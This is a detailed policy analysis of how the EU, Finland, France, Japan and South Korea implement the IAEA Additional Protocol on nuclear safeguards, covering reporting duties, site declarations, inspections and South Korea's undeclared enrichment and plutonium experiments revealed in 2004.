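Annex III, printed with the protocol in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1999), covers sales between member states. Each state must give the IAEA the same information about listed equipment going to another member state as about equipment leaving the EU. The Commission does the same for impure uranium and thorium, whether the buyer wants the material for nuclear or other purposes. This covers the Finnish cobalt company's shipments of uranium solution to France if they exceed ten tons in a year. The German government cannot look up an equipment sale to another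 member state in customs records, so it has to rely on the manufacturer to report it or on other controls.

Some listed goods must be declared only above a certain quantity. For heavy water and other deuterium compounds, the threshold is 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms to any one country within twelve months, and for nuclear-grade graphite it is 30 tons. The limit applies to the receiving country, so two companies that each sell it 120 kilograms of deuterium can together create an export that their government must declare. Neither company can know this from its own sales, so the government has to collect figures from sellers below the limit. For graphite, it must also decide whether the buyer wants the material for a reactor.

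Annex III also makes the Commission responsible for its own nuclear laboratories, which its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, runs in several member states. The Commission carries out the duties that the protocol gives to states for these laboratories, and works with the host country where appropriate.

A state can also hand some of its own tasks to the Commission. It informs the other parties of its decision in a side letter, and the Commission informs them that it accepts. Annex III refers to "certain provisions", so a government could presumably hand over reporting on equipment exports and keep reporting on research. The annex doesn't name the states that use this option, because each can decide later. Finland sent its own declarations to the IAEA in 2004, so it evidently kept at least the main tasks.

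Side letters, which let the Commission compile and send a state's declaration, would suit a small country with few declarable activities and few officials who understand them. But they apply "without prejudice to the respective competences and responsibilities" of the Commission and the states, and they do not extend the Euratom regulation to a university without nuclear material. The country would still need national law for the harder part of the job, which is finding the university and obliging it to report.

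### Describing a site

Most of the regulation concerns nuclear accounts, which companies would have to keep even without the Additional Protocol. A few provisions serve the protocol directly. The most important is Article 6, on sites. The state designates a representative for each nuclear site on its territory, who can be a person, a company or another body. The representative sends the Commission a general description of the site, including its map and buildings, within 120 days of the protocol's entry into force in that country, and updates it by 1 April every year.

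The deadlines leave the authorities different amounts of time.

| What the company or representative sends | Deadline for the Commission to receive it | Deadline for the IAEA to receive the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Update of the site description | 1 April | 15 May |
| New location of certain waste | 31 January | 15 May |
| Plan to process such waste further | 200 days before the work starts | 180 days before |

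Six weeks is a short time to check the description of a large research centre, especially since the Commission and the state both have to declare it. The Commission can ask for more detail, and the answer is due within 15 days.

Article 6 separates the job of sending the description from responsibility for its contents. For example, a research centre might have a reactor, a workshop that has never held nuclear material and an office block rented to a software company. If the state makes the reactor's operator the site representative, the operator must gather the information about all three buildings and send it on time. Operators are responsible for the correctness and completeness of what concerns their own installations, which here includes any mistake in describing the reactor building. The state is responsible if the description still calls the workshop empty after a new tenant has started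 making centrifuge parts there.

This is fair to the operator, who may know little about what its neighbours do. But the representative must collect information by a fixed date and has no power under Article 6 to make the tenant supply it. A landlord can use the lease to require the tenant to do so. Otherwise the representative depends on goodwill or national law.

The Commission also has little power over the tenant. The regulation does not provide for fines, and the sanctions in the Euratom Treaty range from a warning to the withdrawal of an operator's nuclear material. Withdrawing the material would close a fuel plant but would not affect a workshop that has none.

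A building can appear in the declarations more than once. If the workshop did publicly funded research on reprocessing, it would appear in both the Commission's and the state's site descriptions, and in the state's list of research projects. The operator also describes its installation to the Commission in a document that the regulation does not allow it to combine with the site description. This repetition is tedious for the people who write the descriptions, but it lets the IAEA compare entries and ask about inconsistencies, such as a room that one entry calls a store and another calls a laboratory.

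### From the 2005 regulation to the 2025 one

When the protocol took effect on 30 April 2004, the Commission was still working under a 1976 regulation. A new regulation was meant to give it the legal basis for its part of the declarations. According to Karila, experts from the member states finished work on the text in March 2004, but the Commission adopted it only on 8 February 2005 and published it at the end of that month. The first declaration had been due by 27 October 2004. The Commission could use the accounts it already received under the old rules, and for the rest it presumably relied on cooperation or national law. The United States issued its regulation before the protocol took effect, and took almost five years longer.

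The protocol was slow to take effect because every party had to wait for the last one. Finland ratified it in August 2000, but the protocols for all fifteen countries then in the EU came into force together nearly four years later. The IAEA announced that this happened when the Commission reported that Euratom had met its own requirements.

Regulation 302/2005 then stayed in force for twenty years. Its replacement took effect on 6 July 2025 and applies directly in every member state, so parliaments do not have to turn it into national law. The main changes, according to the European Commission (2025), include further requirements for electronic reporting, clearer definitions and a better fit with Euratom's agreements with other countries. Operators must now send their descriptions of installations, site descriptions and accounts electronically. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission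 described this as contributing to its general digital strategy.

The new form for site descriptions has applied since 16 December 2025, so representatives first needed it for the update due on 1 April 2026. But operators keep using the old formats for most of the nuclear accounts until 16 October 2028.

The regulation also aims for what it calls a more graded approach, with duties in proportion to how useful the material would be for weapons. It measures this in effective kilograms. One effective kilogram is any of the following:

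- 1 kilogram of plutonium
- 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%
- 10 tons of natural uranium
- 20 tons of thorium or depleted uranium

The last two match the protocol's thresholds for stocks of impure uranium and thorium. A place that uses one effective kilogram or less counts as a "location outside facilities". The Commission can issue one decision for many such places instead of writing rules for each.

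Some of these holders can replace their monthly accounts with a yearly report due on 31 January. They include companies that use depleted uranium only for non-nuclear purposes and laboratories whose small stocks stay unchanged for years. Such exceptions existed before 2025, and in 2004 all of Finland's minor holders applied to renew theirs.

A government can also ask the Commission to treat a group of small holders as a single national location. A national authority then reports for the whole group, whose combined stock may not exceed one effective kilogram. In 2004, ten such organisations in Finland together held about 918 kilograms of depleted uranium, mostly as radiation shielding, and traces of other material. That is roughly 0.05 effective kilograms, a twentieth of the limit, so one group could have included all ten. Each holder must still check its stock, and the authority must identify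 it in the inventory that goes to the Commission. The group may count as one site, in which case one site description could replace ten.

This kind of relief suits a steelworks that has a piece of shielding containing nuclear material but no staff to spare for nuclear material accounting. It works because the authority already knows the members of the group. It does not benefit organisations without nuclear material or help the authority find them.

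Companies get a fairly general promise of secrecy. The Commission applies its own security rules to the information it receives and, according to the regulation's preamble, "should make every effort" to protect commercial secrets. It may pass the information to the IAEA, whose confidentiality rules then apply. National law covers what a university reports to its ministry. An operator whose site description goes to both the Commission and the ministry relies on both to keep it confidential.

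The Commission must evaluate the regulation within ten years and publish guidelines on how to apply it. In a statement recorded by the Council of the European Union (2025), the Commission promised to consult the member states and others affected before amending the guidelines.

### France's separate arrangements

France's own safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA took effect in September 1981. Its Additional Protocol came into force on the same day as the one for the states without nuclear weapons. Under Article 39 of the 2025 regulation, the duties to describe sites and to give advance notice of waste processing do not apply in France, so a French research centre with a reactor needs no site representative.

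The regulation does not apply to French installations or nuclear material that France has assigned to defence. Where France might assign an installation or material to defence later, the Commission and the French government agree on how far the rules apply. A plant that alternates between civil material and material that might later be assigned to defence must still describe its installation to the Commission. So must a plant that handles civil and defence material at the same time, with exceptions for national security. Both kinds of plant must account for their civil material.

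France thus has more to negotiate than the United States, which decides alone what to exclude. The French government decides what belongs to defence, but it has to agree with the Commission on how to treat mixed plants, where Commission inspectors keep the right to check civil material. These terms concern nuclear material under Euratom law. As elsewhere in the EU, the regulation does not cover a French laboratory or factory that has no nuclear material, and only French law could require it to report.

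### Finland

When Finland joined the EU in 1995, Euratom's safeguards system began to cover its nuclear material. Finland kept its national system as well because the state itself remained bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a result, STUK already had a register of nuclear material, a licensing system and inspectors when the Additional Protocol arrived.

In March 2004 STUK discussed the practical arrangements with the IAEA, and in April its staff went to Luxembourg to do the same with the Commission. Amendments to the Nuclear Energy Act took effect in May, slightly after the protocol did. Finland sent its declarations to the IAEA on 8 July, 69 days after the protocol's entry into force and within the 180 days allowed. The STUK section that did this work had six experts, one of them part-time, who were also responsible for inspections, transport of radioactive material and preparations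 for burying spent fuel.

Finnish law gives STUK oversight of more items than Euratom law gives the Commission. Besides nuclear material, it covers "other nuclear items", which Karila describes as including equipment, components, technology and even agreements. Anyone who wants to possess, transfer, import or export such an item needs a licence or must at least notify STUK. In 2004 the power company TVO obtained licences to import control rods and steam driers, and a chemical supplier obtained one to export deuterium compounds to Estonia. The protocol requires deuterium exports to be declared only when they exceed 200 kilograms a year to one country, so Finnish officials may see shipments that need not be declared to the IAEA, and can add up small sales to check them against that threshold.

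Through these licences, STUK knows most of the organisations it has to ask. Its list for 2004 included two power plants, a research reactor near Helsinki, the cobalt producer, an airline's engineering company, several metal firms and the national geological survey. It also included two universities. The physics department at Jyväskylä used small amounts of nuclear material as accelerator targets, and the radiochemistry laboratory at Helsinki had some in storage.

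The list had hardly grown by 2021. Peri (2022), in *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland*, counted 13 minor holders and described the country's nuclear industry as rather limited, apart from its power stations. The licence holders, including Helsinki, have officers responsible for safeguards. STUK encourages these officers to improve their organisation's controls and its handbook on nuclear material.

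Helsinki's radiochemistry laboratory was also the first place in Finland that the IAEA visited under the protocol, on 21 December 2004. It had about 59 kilograms of natural and depleted uranium, 300 grams of enriched uranium and 3 grams of plutonium, but was doing no nuclear work at the time. A university can therefore attract inspectors within months of the first declaration. The visit is weaker evidence of how well a state finds unknown laboratories, because this one was already in the nuclear accounts.

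The licensing system works less well for research that uses no licensed item. A group that models a reprocessing plant on computers, or tests chemicals on harmless substitutes, has no uranium for STUK to count. The category of "technology" might cover some of this work, but only if the group realises that its knowledge or designs are nuclear items. STUK has acknowledged the difficulty in general terms. *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland* (Hämäläinen and Karhu, 2008) describes sensitive nuclear technology and dual-use items, which have both nuclear and other uses, as "less easily mapped and tracked" than nuclear material.

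Another gap in the rules affected ONKALO, an underground research facility that the waste company Posiva began excavating in 2004 at Olkiluoto, on Finland's west coast. The facility contained no nuclear material but was likely to become part of a permanent repository for spent fuel. Karila explains that neither the Finnish Nuclear Energy Act nor the Commission's regulation would apply to the tunnels until it was clear, and officially accepted, that spent fuel would pass through them. By then it would have been too late for the IAEA to observe the excavation, and hard to prove that nobody had dug an extra chamber.

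Finland declared the project anyway, as part of its ten-year plans for the fuel cycle. STUK also offered to keep the IAEA informed about the digging and drew up safeguards requirements specifically for ONKALO. By the end of 2004, Posiva had sent STUK its first reports under those requirements, although it had no nuclear material on its premises. The 2025 regulation would cover a new repository earlier, because it treats one as an installation from the planning stage and requires a preliminary description once the main design options are settled.

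Finland's record since then looks good. By March 2005, STUK had received 21 statements from the IAEA on the inspections of 2004, and none contained an outstanding question, though eight more had yet to arrive. In 2021 STUK carried out 41 inspections and, according to Peri, found that materials and activities matched what the operators had reported. The IAEA required one action from a Finnish operator that year. These results come mainly from checks on licence holders and show that licence holders keep accurate accounts, but they are much weaker evidence that no unlicensed laboratory or workshop is missing from Finland's declarations.

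The large companies also have some influence over who inspects them. STUK asks the biggest holders of nuclear material to comment on the names of proposed IAEA inspectors. In 2004 the two largest holders objected to two candidates, and STUK supported the objection. After the Additional Protocol took effect, Finland accepted 186 of the 188 inspectors on the IAEA's list. Under the protocol, the Commission formally tells the IAEA about any rejection. STUK does not consult small university laboratories, so they have no comparable way to object.

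Finland is reforming the law behind this system. The government sent parliament a bill in March 2026 to replace the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 and amend 14 other laws, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. According to Business Finland's *Nuclear energy sector in transition* (2026), the reform is expected to be completed in 2027 and would simplify the rules for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories.

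The protocol's distinction between public and private research would matter more if there were more private reactor companies. If a Finnish start-up designing a small reactor with investors' money takes a grant from Business Finland, a government agency, the government presumably has to declare the work from then on. Officials would learn of the project from the grant application, just when the duty begins, but they might never learn of a competitor that did not apply.

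### Overlapping inspections and late paperwork

Finland's experience also bears on a common complaint about two-level systems, that companies have to do everything twice. Operators send their accounts to the Commission in Luxembourg and copies to STUK. Copying a report takes little effort, but duplicate inspections take more. At both Finnish power stations in 2004, STUK, the IAEA and the Commission all identified the fuel in the reactors before the operators closed them. The IAEA and the Commission had agreed to cooperate to reduce such duplication, and Annex III of the Additional Protocol commits them to avoid it where the protocol's measures involve nuclear material. But Karila found that inspection days in Finland had not fallen and that the two bodies' activities still overlapped.

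That was in the protocol's first year, and most of the overlap came from the older safeguards on nuclear material. A university without such material would not face this overlap, since the Commission has no reason to visit. The risk is instead that each authority leaves the university to the other. The protocol clearly makes the states responsible for declaring research, but 26 governments have to act on this separately, and their resources differ. Finnish and Swedish experts spent much of 2004 helping Hungary's nuclear authority prepare its safeguards for EU membership, and concluded that it still had work to do on its organisation, resources and procedures.

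The Commission has also had trouble with its own deadlines. It writes detailed safeguards rules for each large installation after consulting the operator and the state. For the Olkiluoto power station, it asked for comments in 2001 and received them from TVO and STUK, but had not finished the rules by the end of 2004. The preamble to the 2025 regulation addresses such delays by committing the Commission to "strive" to adopt these rules before an installation starts operating, and to give operators timely feedback. The Commission's inspectors do have one firm deadline. They must send their first observations or questions within six months of receiving an operator's description of its installation. The operator then has 30 days to reply, unless the two agree on a different period.

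## Japan: field trials, an amended nuclear law and a central data office

Japan brought its protocol into force on 16 December 1999, more than four years before the EU's non-nuclear-weapon members and nine before the United States. It was the first country with nuclear power reactors to do so. Japan moved quickly partly because its officials had tried out the protocol with the IAEA before it became binding.

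Japan itself proposed the field trials. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), they ran from March 1998, nine months before Japan signed the protocol, to December 1999. They took place at the research centres in Tokai and Oarai, north-east of Tokyo, and dealt mainly with complementary access. The Authority says that through the trials, both sides came to interpret the protocol's requirements in the same way, worked out procedures for visits, and identified the information that managed access would have to protect.

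The IAEA compiled the experience from the trials in a report in September 2000. The 180-day deadline for Japan's first declaration had passed in June, and the first real visit was two months away. The officials and operators who had taken part in the trials presumably did not need to wait for the report.

Holding the trials at Tokai and Oarai limits what they could show. These places had reactors or fuel plants, nuclear accounts and staff who were used to inspectors, none of which a metalworking firm has. The difference seems to matter, because the Authority later found that staff at the places inspectors visit to settle a question know less about safeguards and need instruction beforehand.

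### A duty for factories

In 1999, Japan's parliament added the new duties to the country's 1957 reactor regulation law, which covers licensing for the use of nuclear material. Japanese Law Translation publishes the act, *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律* (1957), in Japanese and English. Article 61-9-4 applies to anyone who carries out "international specified activities", which the act defines as the activities in Annex I of the protocol. The annex lists the manufacturing that must be declared, such as making rotor tubes for gas centrifuges. Because the act refers to the annex instead of copying it, a change to the annex also changes the Japanese duty.

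Article 61-9-4 exempts work that uses "international controlled material", meaning nuclear material, reactors and equipment already under safeguards or a nuclear trade agreement. Companies that use it report under other parts of the act. The article therefore targets factories that the nuclear regulator would otherwise have no reason to know about.

| Event | Who must notify the Authority | Deadline |
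|---|---|---|
| Listed work starts | Whoever does the work | 30 days |
| A notified fact changes | The same | 30 days |
| All the listed work ends | The same | Set by the Authority's rules |
| The company dissolves or the owner dies | Liquidator, successor company or heir | Set by the Authority's rules |

The notice gives the person's or company's name and address, the type of activity, its scale, the place and the expected duration. Japan's 30-day deadline can give officials most of a year to ask questions before the declaration is due, whereas American manufacturers can wait until the following January to report new work. The act does not require a yearly report from a factory whose details have not changed, but the Authority can require one under Article 67.

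A newer Japanese text of the act from Japanese Law Translation sets a fine of up to ¥1 million for a missing or false notice. A court can fine both the company and the employee responsible. At recent exchange rates, the maximum fine is less than a quarter of the American civil penalty, and unlike the American law, the act sets no prison term for these violations.

The Japanese fine may still cover more offenders, because American penalties apply only to "willful" violations. Japan's Penal Code also requires intent for most crimes, but under it ignorance of the law is not an excuse. A company that knew it was making centrifuge rotors but had never read Article 61-9-4 might therefore be liable in Japan.

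### Research without a matching duty

Annex I does not include research. A university group that tests a reprocessing solvent without nuclear material is not carrying out a listed activity, so Article 61-9-4 does not require it to report the work. Instead, the science ministry (MEXT) and the economy ministry (METI) tell the Nuclear Regulation Authority about fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material.

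Japan's approach should work reasonably well for research that a ministry pays for, since the grant files name the project and the laboratory. It is likely to work less well for a start-up that develops a laser enrichment method with investors' money, because someone in a ministry has to notice the start-up, whereas in the United States the start-up itself must file a form.

As a fallback, Article 67(5) lets the Authority require a report from users of controlled material "and other persons", as far as it needs one to report or explain something to the IAEA. The power covers matters the IAEA has asked about and others that the Cabinet specifies by order. A university that ignores such a demand, or answers it falsely, faces the same fine of up to ¥1 million. The Authority can use this power only if it knows whom to ask, a limit that also applies to BIS's compliance letters.

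This is not clearly a weakness. The American reporting duty is stricter in law, but it brings in so few forms on private research that the United States may learn of no more such research than two well-informed ministries would.

### When inspectors ask to come in

The amended act also specifies who may enter private premises. Article 68(8) lets people designated by the IAEA enter offices, factories and "other places" within the limits of the protocol, inspect books and documents, and take the smallest samples a test requires. An official from the Authority must be present, and in some cases a Foreign Ministry official must be too. Under Article 68(4), the Authority's own staff may enter beforehand to make sure the visit can go ahead.

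Anyone who refuses or obstructs the IAEA's inspectors risks a fine of up to ¥1 million. Unlike American law, Japan's act does not require a warrant when an owner refuses consent. But Article 68 contains no procedure for forced entry, so if an owner chose to pay the fine, the government would have to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

The act protects employees more than premises. IAEA inspectors may question people during inspections under the older safeguards agreement, but Article 68(8) does not list questioning among the things they may do on visits under the protocol. The Authority's staff can still ask questions under their own powers, so a factory engineer has a legal duty to answer them but apparently not the IAEA inspectors.

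### The path to Vienna

Most of the information goes to the Authority, but it does not all start with the company or university concerned.

| Information | Who supplies it | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on nuclear sites | Site operators | The Authority |
| Listed manufacturing | Factories | The Authority |
| Research without nuclear material | MEXT and METI | The Authority |
| Trade in listed equipment | METI | The Foreign Ministry |

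The Authority passes what it receives to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation that has processed Japan's safeguards data since 1977. The Center checks that each entry follows the required form, compares the descriptions with one another and with the site maps, and translates them into English. The Authority then sends the result to the Foreign Ministry, which delivers it to the IAEA.

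Declarations under the protocol consist largely of descriptions, unlike accounts of nuclear material, which are mostly numbers that a computer can compare with last month's. The Nuclear Regulation Authority found that operators needed instruction to write useful descriptions, so the Center issues guidance based on earlier declarations. A central office is well placed to write this guidance because it sees the mistakes of every operator, which a university's own safeguards officer does not.

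The government provides most of the Center's money, but the Center is not a government department. In the 2018 financial year it had a budget of ¥3.1 billion, about $26 million at the Authority's exchange rate, and some 160 staff. By 2022 it had about 170, according to a brochure from the Nuclear Material Control Center. The budget does not show what the declarations cost, because most of the staff's work concerns nuclear material, including inspections and laboratory analysis, rather than the protocol.

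One concern about giving companies' data to an outside body is that body's independence. In a brochure from about 2008, the Nuclear Material Control Center said it did research for Japanese power companies, whose reports it also checks. The act deals with this in general terms, by allowing the Authority to designate a data office only if the office's other work is unlikely to interfere with the data processing. The Authority also approves the office's rules, budget and business plan, and can inspect its books.

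The other concern is secrecy. Article 61-18 forbids the Center's present and former staff to reveal secrets they learn through "information processing work", and a leak can bring up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000. The American reporting statute has no such penalty. But the Japanese act defines information processing work as handling information about the use of controlled material, and a factory notifies under Article 61-9-4 because it uses none. Read literally, the penalty might not cover a leak of that factory's notice. A court could well read the duty more broadly, though, and the Center's contracts or internal rules may protect such notices.

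With the Center's help, the government also sends the IAEA translated summaries of Japanese news articles every week and of academic and scientific articles every month. It supplies a full translation if the IAEA asks for one. The protocol does not require any of this. The articles may reveal research that the ministries have missed, because a chemist who never thinks about safeguards may still publish a paper on a reprocessing solvent, but they would not reveal enrichment research that a company keeps secret.

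### From the science ministry to the Authority

MEXT ran the system until April 2013, when the Nuclear Regulation Authority took over safeguards. Japan had created the Authority after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 as a regulator independent of the bodies that promote nuclear energy, and it opened in September 2012. The Japan Safeguards Office, which compiles the declarations, moved from the ministry to the Authority and kept its name.

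For companies and universities, the change was probably smaller than it looks on an organisation chart, because the Center kept its role and the Foreign Ministry remained the channel to the IAEA. MEXT, however, oversees universities and funds much of their work, and before 2013 it also prepared the declarations. Japan gained a more independent regulator, but MEXT now has to pass what it knows about research to another body, so the declaration depends on cooperation between agencies.

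### What the figures cover

According to the Authority, minor users outside the nuclear industry sent 3,504 of Japan's 4,636 accounting reports in 2019, because each normally reports twice a year. They made up 1,786 of the country's 2,091 licensed facilities and other holders of nuclear material. Each may hold up to 300 grams of natural or depleted uranium and 900 grams of thorium. A typical use is staining samples for an electron microscope.

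Those reports concern nuclear material, and the Authority's table for 2019 has no column for notices from manufacturers, declared research projects, or late and corrected reports. The Center contacts operators when their accounts need correcting, so the Authority could presumably count the corrections. Without such numbers, an outsider can see that the system handles a lot of reports but not how complete the declarations are.

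Inspectors made their first visit in Japan under the protocol in November 2000. They had made 455 by the end of 2018, or about 25 a year, and made another 24 in 2019. About nine in ten of the visits up to 2018 were to check that nothing undeclared was present, mostly on nuclear sites. Laboratories and factories outside nuclear sites are not open to visits of that kind, so they received at most about 45 visits in those eighteen years, or two or three a year nationwide.

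The Authority's chart of these visits lists universities as a separate category, so some universities have received inspectors. Several of them have research reactors, which count as sites. A visit to a university or factory without nuclear material is unlikely, and the IAEA usually asks a question first. The Authority recommends telling anyone who receives such a question that an inspector may follow.

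### New rules in 2024

The duties have grown since those figures. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *国際規制物資の使用等に関する規則等の全部改正について* (2024) explains reporting rules that took effect on 1 October 2024. Each year, site operators must describe the buildings on their site as they stood on 31 December, attach a map and send both to the Authority within a month. They must also promptly report any change to their list of places where they might need managed access, or to their reasons for needing it.

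The Authority encourages operators to report early when building work will close off an area, because the IAEA may then be able to plan its visits around the work. Operators can send the notice in any format and before the dates are final, and the Authority converts it into the IAEA's format.

Small users gained less. A laboratory that imports or exports even a few grams of uranium must now keep accounts as full as the nuclear industry's and is open to inspection. It must get its revised accounting rules approved before the first shipment, then announce each import two weeks ahead and each export a month before loading. The Authority expects routine IAEA inspections only once every few years if nothing is wrong, and the laboratory can return to the lighter rules when it stops importing and exporting. These requirements come from the older safeguards agreement, not the Additional Protocol,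 but the same university office may have to meet the requirements of both.

The Authority's *国際規制物資の使用等に関する規則等の改正案に対する意見公募の結果及び改正案の決定* (2024) reports 20 comments from a 30-day consultation on the changes. That is far more than BIS received in 2008, probably because the Japanese changes affected many licensees whom the Authority could already reach.

### Who got fewer inspections

Fuller declarations could bring Japan's nuclear operators fewer inspections. Under the older agreement, inspectors checked spent fuel frequently, in case somebody removed it and extracted the plutonium at a hidden plant. The IAEA can check the fuel less often if it is confident that no such plant exists, and that confidence rests partly on what the state declares about research, factories and trade.

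In June 2004 the IAEA reported its first broader conclusion for Japan, covering 2003, and it has renewed that conclusion in the years since. In September 2004 it began applying integrated safeguards, which combine the measures of both agreements and replace some scheduled inspections with random ones at short notice. Japan was the first country with extensive nuclear activities to come under integrated safeguards. By then, companies had been subject to the new duties for almost five years.

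The IAEA extended the arrangement in stages:

- 2004: most power reactors, research reactors and stores of spent fuel
- 2005: reactors that use plutonium fuel, and plants that make uranium fuel
- 2008: the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and the main site at Tokai
- 2009 and 2010: the Monju reactor and the site at Oarai
- 2011: the enrichment plants, small facilities and other small holders of nuclear material

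According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the change reduced the IAEA's inspection work, especially at ordinary power reactors and uranium fuel plants. But visits became less predictable, so operators had to rehearse for them and keep staff ready. Fuel plants also send the IAEA operating data in advance so that inspectors can arrive at short notice and compare it with what they find.

Later inspection figures cannot show how large the saving was, because most Japanese reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident and a stopped reactor needs a different pattern of inspection under any agreement. The IAEA also continued to inspect Japan more than any other country. The Authority's own account is better evidence, though the Authority has some interest in describing the policy as a success.

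The benefit reached universities unevenly. A university with a research reactor was in the first group, in 2004, while one with a small stock of uranium under safeguards waited until 2011 and probably had few inspections that could be cut. The 1,786 minor users gained nothing directly, since the IAEA had already exempted their material from safeguards.

The IAEA had no routine inspections to reduce at a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory that tests solvents without uranium. Under the protocol, inspectors may visit either one, and the factory has a legal duty to notify. Information from such sites helped to justify fewer inspections, but the power companies received most of the relief. The burden is probably light, if a Japanese notice takes anything like the few hours that BIS estimates for American forms. A manufacturer that supplies power stations might also benefit indirectly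 from its customers' lower costs, but that is a weak reason to file on time. To get information from these bodies, Japan relies on the fine and on ministries that know where to find them.

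## South Korea: laboratory experiments that came to light in 2004

The American, European and Japanese figures count only the reports that arrived, so they don't measure unreported work. In South Korea, some unreported work came to light on 23 August 2004, when the government submitted its first declaration under the Additional Protocol and told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. By November the IAEA knew of other undeclared experiments going back to 1979.

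The laboratory was the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) reports that KAERI confessed the experiments to the science ministry in late June 2004. The protocol had taken effect on 19 February, so the ministry had less than two months left of the 180 days allowed for the first declaration.

### Two hundred milligrams of enriched uranium

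Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. To raise that share, KAERI's scientists used atomic vapour laser isotope separation. The operator heats uranium metal until it evaporates, then shines lasers through the vapour. The lasers are tuned so that only the uranium-235 atoms absorb the light and lose an electron. An electric field then pulls those charged atoms onto a collector plate.

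The main source on the experiments is the IAEA Director General's 2004 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*. The scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. It averaged 10.2% uranium-235, with a peak of 77%, an enrichment level that could in theory be high enough for a weapon. The IAEA confirmed the average from its first samples of the product, and its computer model of the equipment was consistent with the enrichment levels South Korea had reported.

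The government's first account described only three experiments, in January and February 2000, but the IAEA found that the enrichment work had continued in May. KAERI had also carried out at least ten laser-related experiments with uranium since 1993. The scientists first evaporated the metal, then studied which light it absorbed, and finally separated the isotopes. In early September 2004, Kang and colleagues put the number of researchers at four or five, but by November the figure was about 14.

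Because these experiments used uranium, South Korea should have declared them under its older safeguards agreement, in force since 1975, rather than as research under the protocol. KAERI could therefore have listed all its current research projects correctly without mentioning its experiments in 2000.

### What the government disclosed and what inspectors found

| Work | When | Amounts | How the IAEA learned of it |
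|---|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | January to May 2000 | 3.5 kg of uranium metal used, about 200 mg enriched | South Korea disclosed it in August 2004, after refusing two visits |
| Earlier laser tests on uranium | 1993 to 1996 | Not given | The IAEA worked it out from what South Korea told inspectors in autumn 2004 |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | South Korea declared some of the work, and inspections brought out the rest |
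| Plutonium separation | April and May 1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium irradiated, about 0.7 g of plutonium formed | Inspectors found traces in 1997, and South Korea confirmed the experiment in March 2004 |
| Chemical enrichment | 1979 to 1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide | The IAEA asked about it because of open sources, and South Korea confirmed it in October 2004 |

The plutonium experiment took the longest to establish. In November 1997 inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from a shielded room next to a research reactor in Seoul. The IAEA had only recently begun to sample such rooms routinely, so it treated the result with caution and did not consult South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. Later samples confirmed the finding. The IAEA asked again in December 2003, and the government acknowledged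 the experiment on 31 March 2004.

In 1981, KAERI scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly for 82 days. They dissolved it the following spring and tried to extract the plutonium. The irradiation had formed 0.7 grams of plutonium in the fuel, but South Korea expected the solution the chemists obtained to contain less than 40 milligrams.

The nuclear accounts that South Korea sent the IAEA at the time were wrong. The inventory for 31 May 1982 placed the assembly in the reactor, although the chemists had already dissolved it. In September 1983 South Korea listed it as discarded and never irradiated. Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* reports that the science ministry later called the 1983 entry a mistake. A South Korean official told Kerr that the government had no records of the experiment and the scientists had died or gone abroad.

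Inspectors verified the remaining 133 kilograms of uranium metal but could not confirm how much KAERI had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. South Korea said that some uranium concentrate came from ore in a former coal mine, but samples showed depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and does not occur in ore. In November the IAEA was still assessing South Korea's explanation.

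The chemical experiment barely enriched the uranium. The product contained 0.72% uranium-235, which is barely above the natural level. South Korea had left the experiment out of the August declaration and confirmed it only when the IAEA asked. The case shows that published material can fill gaps in a declaration, which supports Japan's practice of sending the IAEA summaries of scientific articles.

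### Why KAERI came forward

The IAEA had been interested in KAERI's laser centre for some time. It asked to visit in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr that the government had no duty to admit inspectors before it ratified the protocol. The IAEA had indeed requested the visits only as a "transparency measure".

Inspectors gained access in March 2004, a few weeks after the protocol took effect. South Korea did not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration, and it still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

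By the August deadline, the government therefore had to give a full account of KAERI's work, which inspectors would then be able to check with samples. Kang and colleagues think KAERI had expected to conceal the experiments because the quantities were so small, but then realized the protocol would make this difficult. A Western diplomat similarly told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the South Koreans probably wanted to disclose the work before inspectors found it.

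The prospect of environmental sampling probably contributed to KAERI's confession about its enrichment work, because KAERI had already seen in Seoul what samples could reveal. Inspectors had no samples from the laser centre when KAERI confessed, so a later article by Hayes and others, quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004), slightly overstates the case when it credits sampling with forcing the disclosure.

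The duty to sign for a complete declaration probably helped too, because it gave the ministry a reason to ask about past work and gave KAERI a deadline for answering. The evidence does not show how much this duty mattered compared with the threat of inspection. An unknown company with a secret enrichment project would have the same duty but would not expect anyone to take samples at its premises, so it would have less reason to confess.

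### What the government knew

South Korea told the IAEA that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge or authorisation. An adviser to President Roh Moo-hyun repeated this on the radio (Taipei Times, 2004). KAERI's head, Chang In-soon, said the scientists had enriched a speck of uranium only "to satisfy their curiosity" (Brooke, 2004, *History Of South Korea's Atom Bomb Program Discussed*).

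However, KAERI was a government laboratory, and South Korea acknowledged that the laboratory's president had authorised the laser experiments. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a diplomat said that KAERI's president had also known about the plutonium work. The claim of ignorance therefore applied to the ministry and the officials above it.

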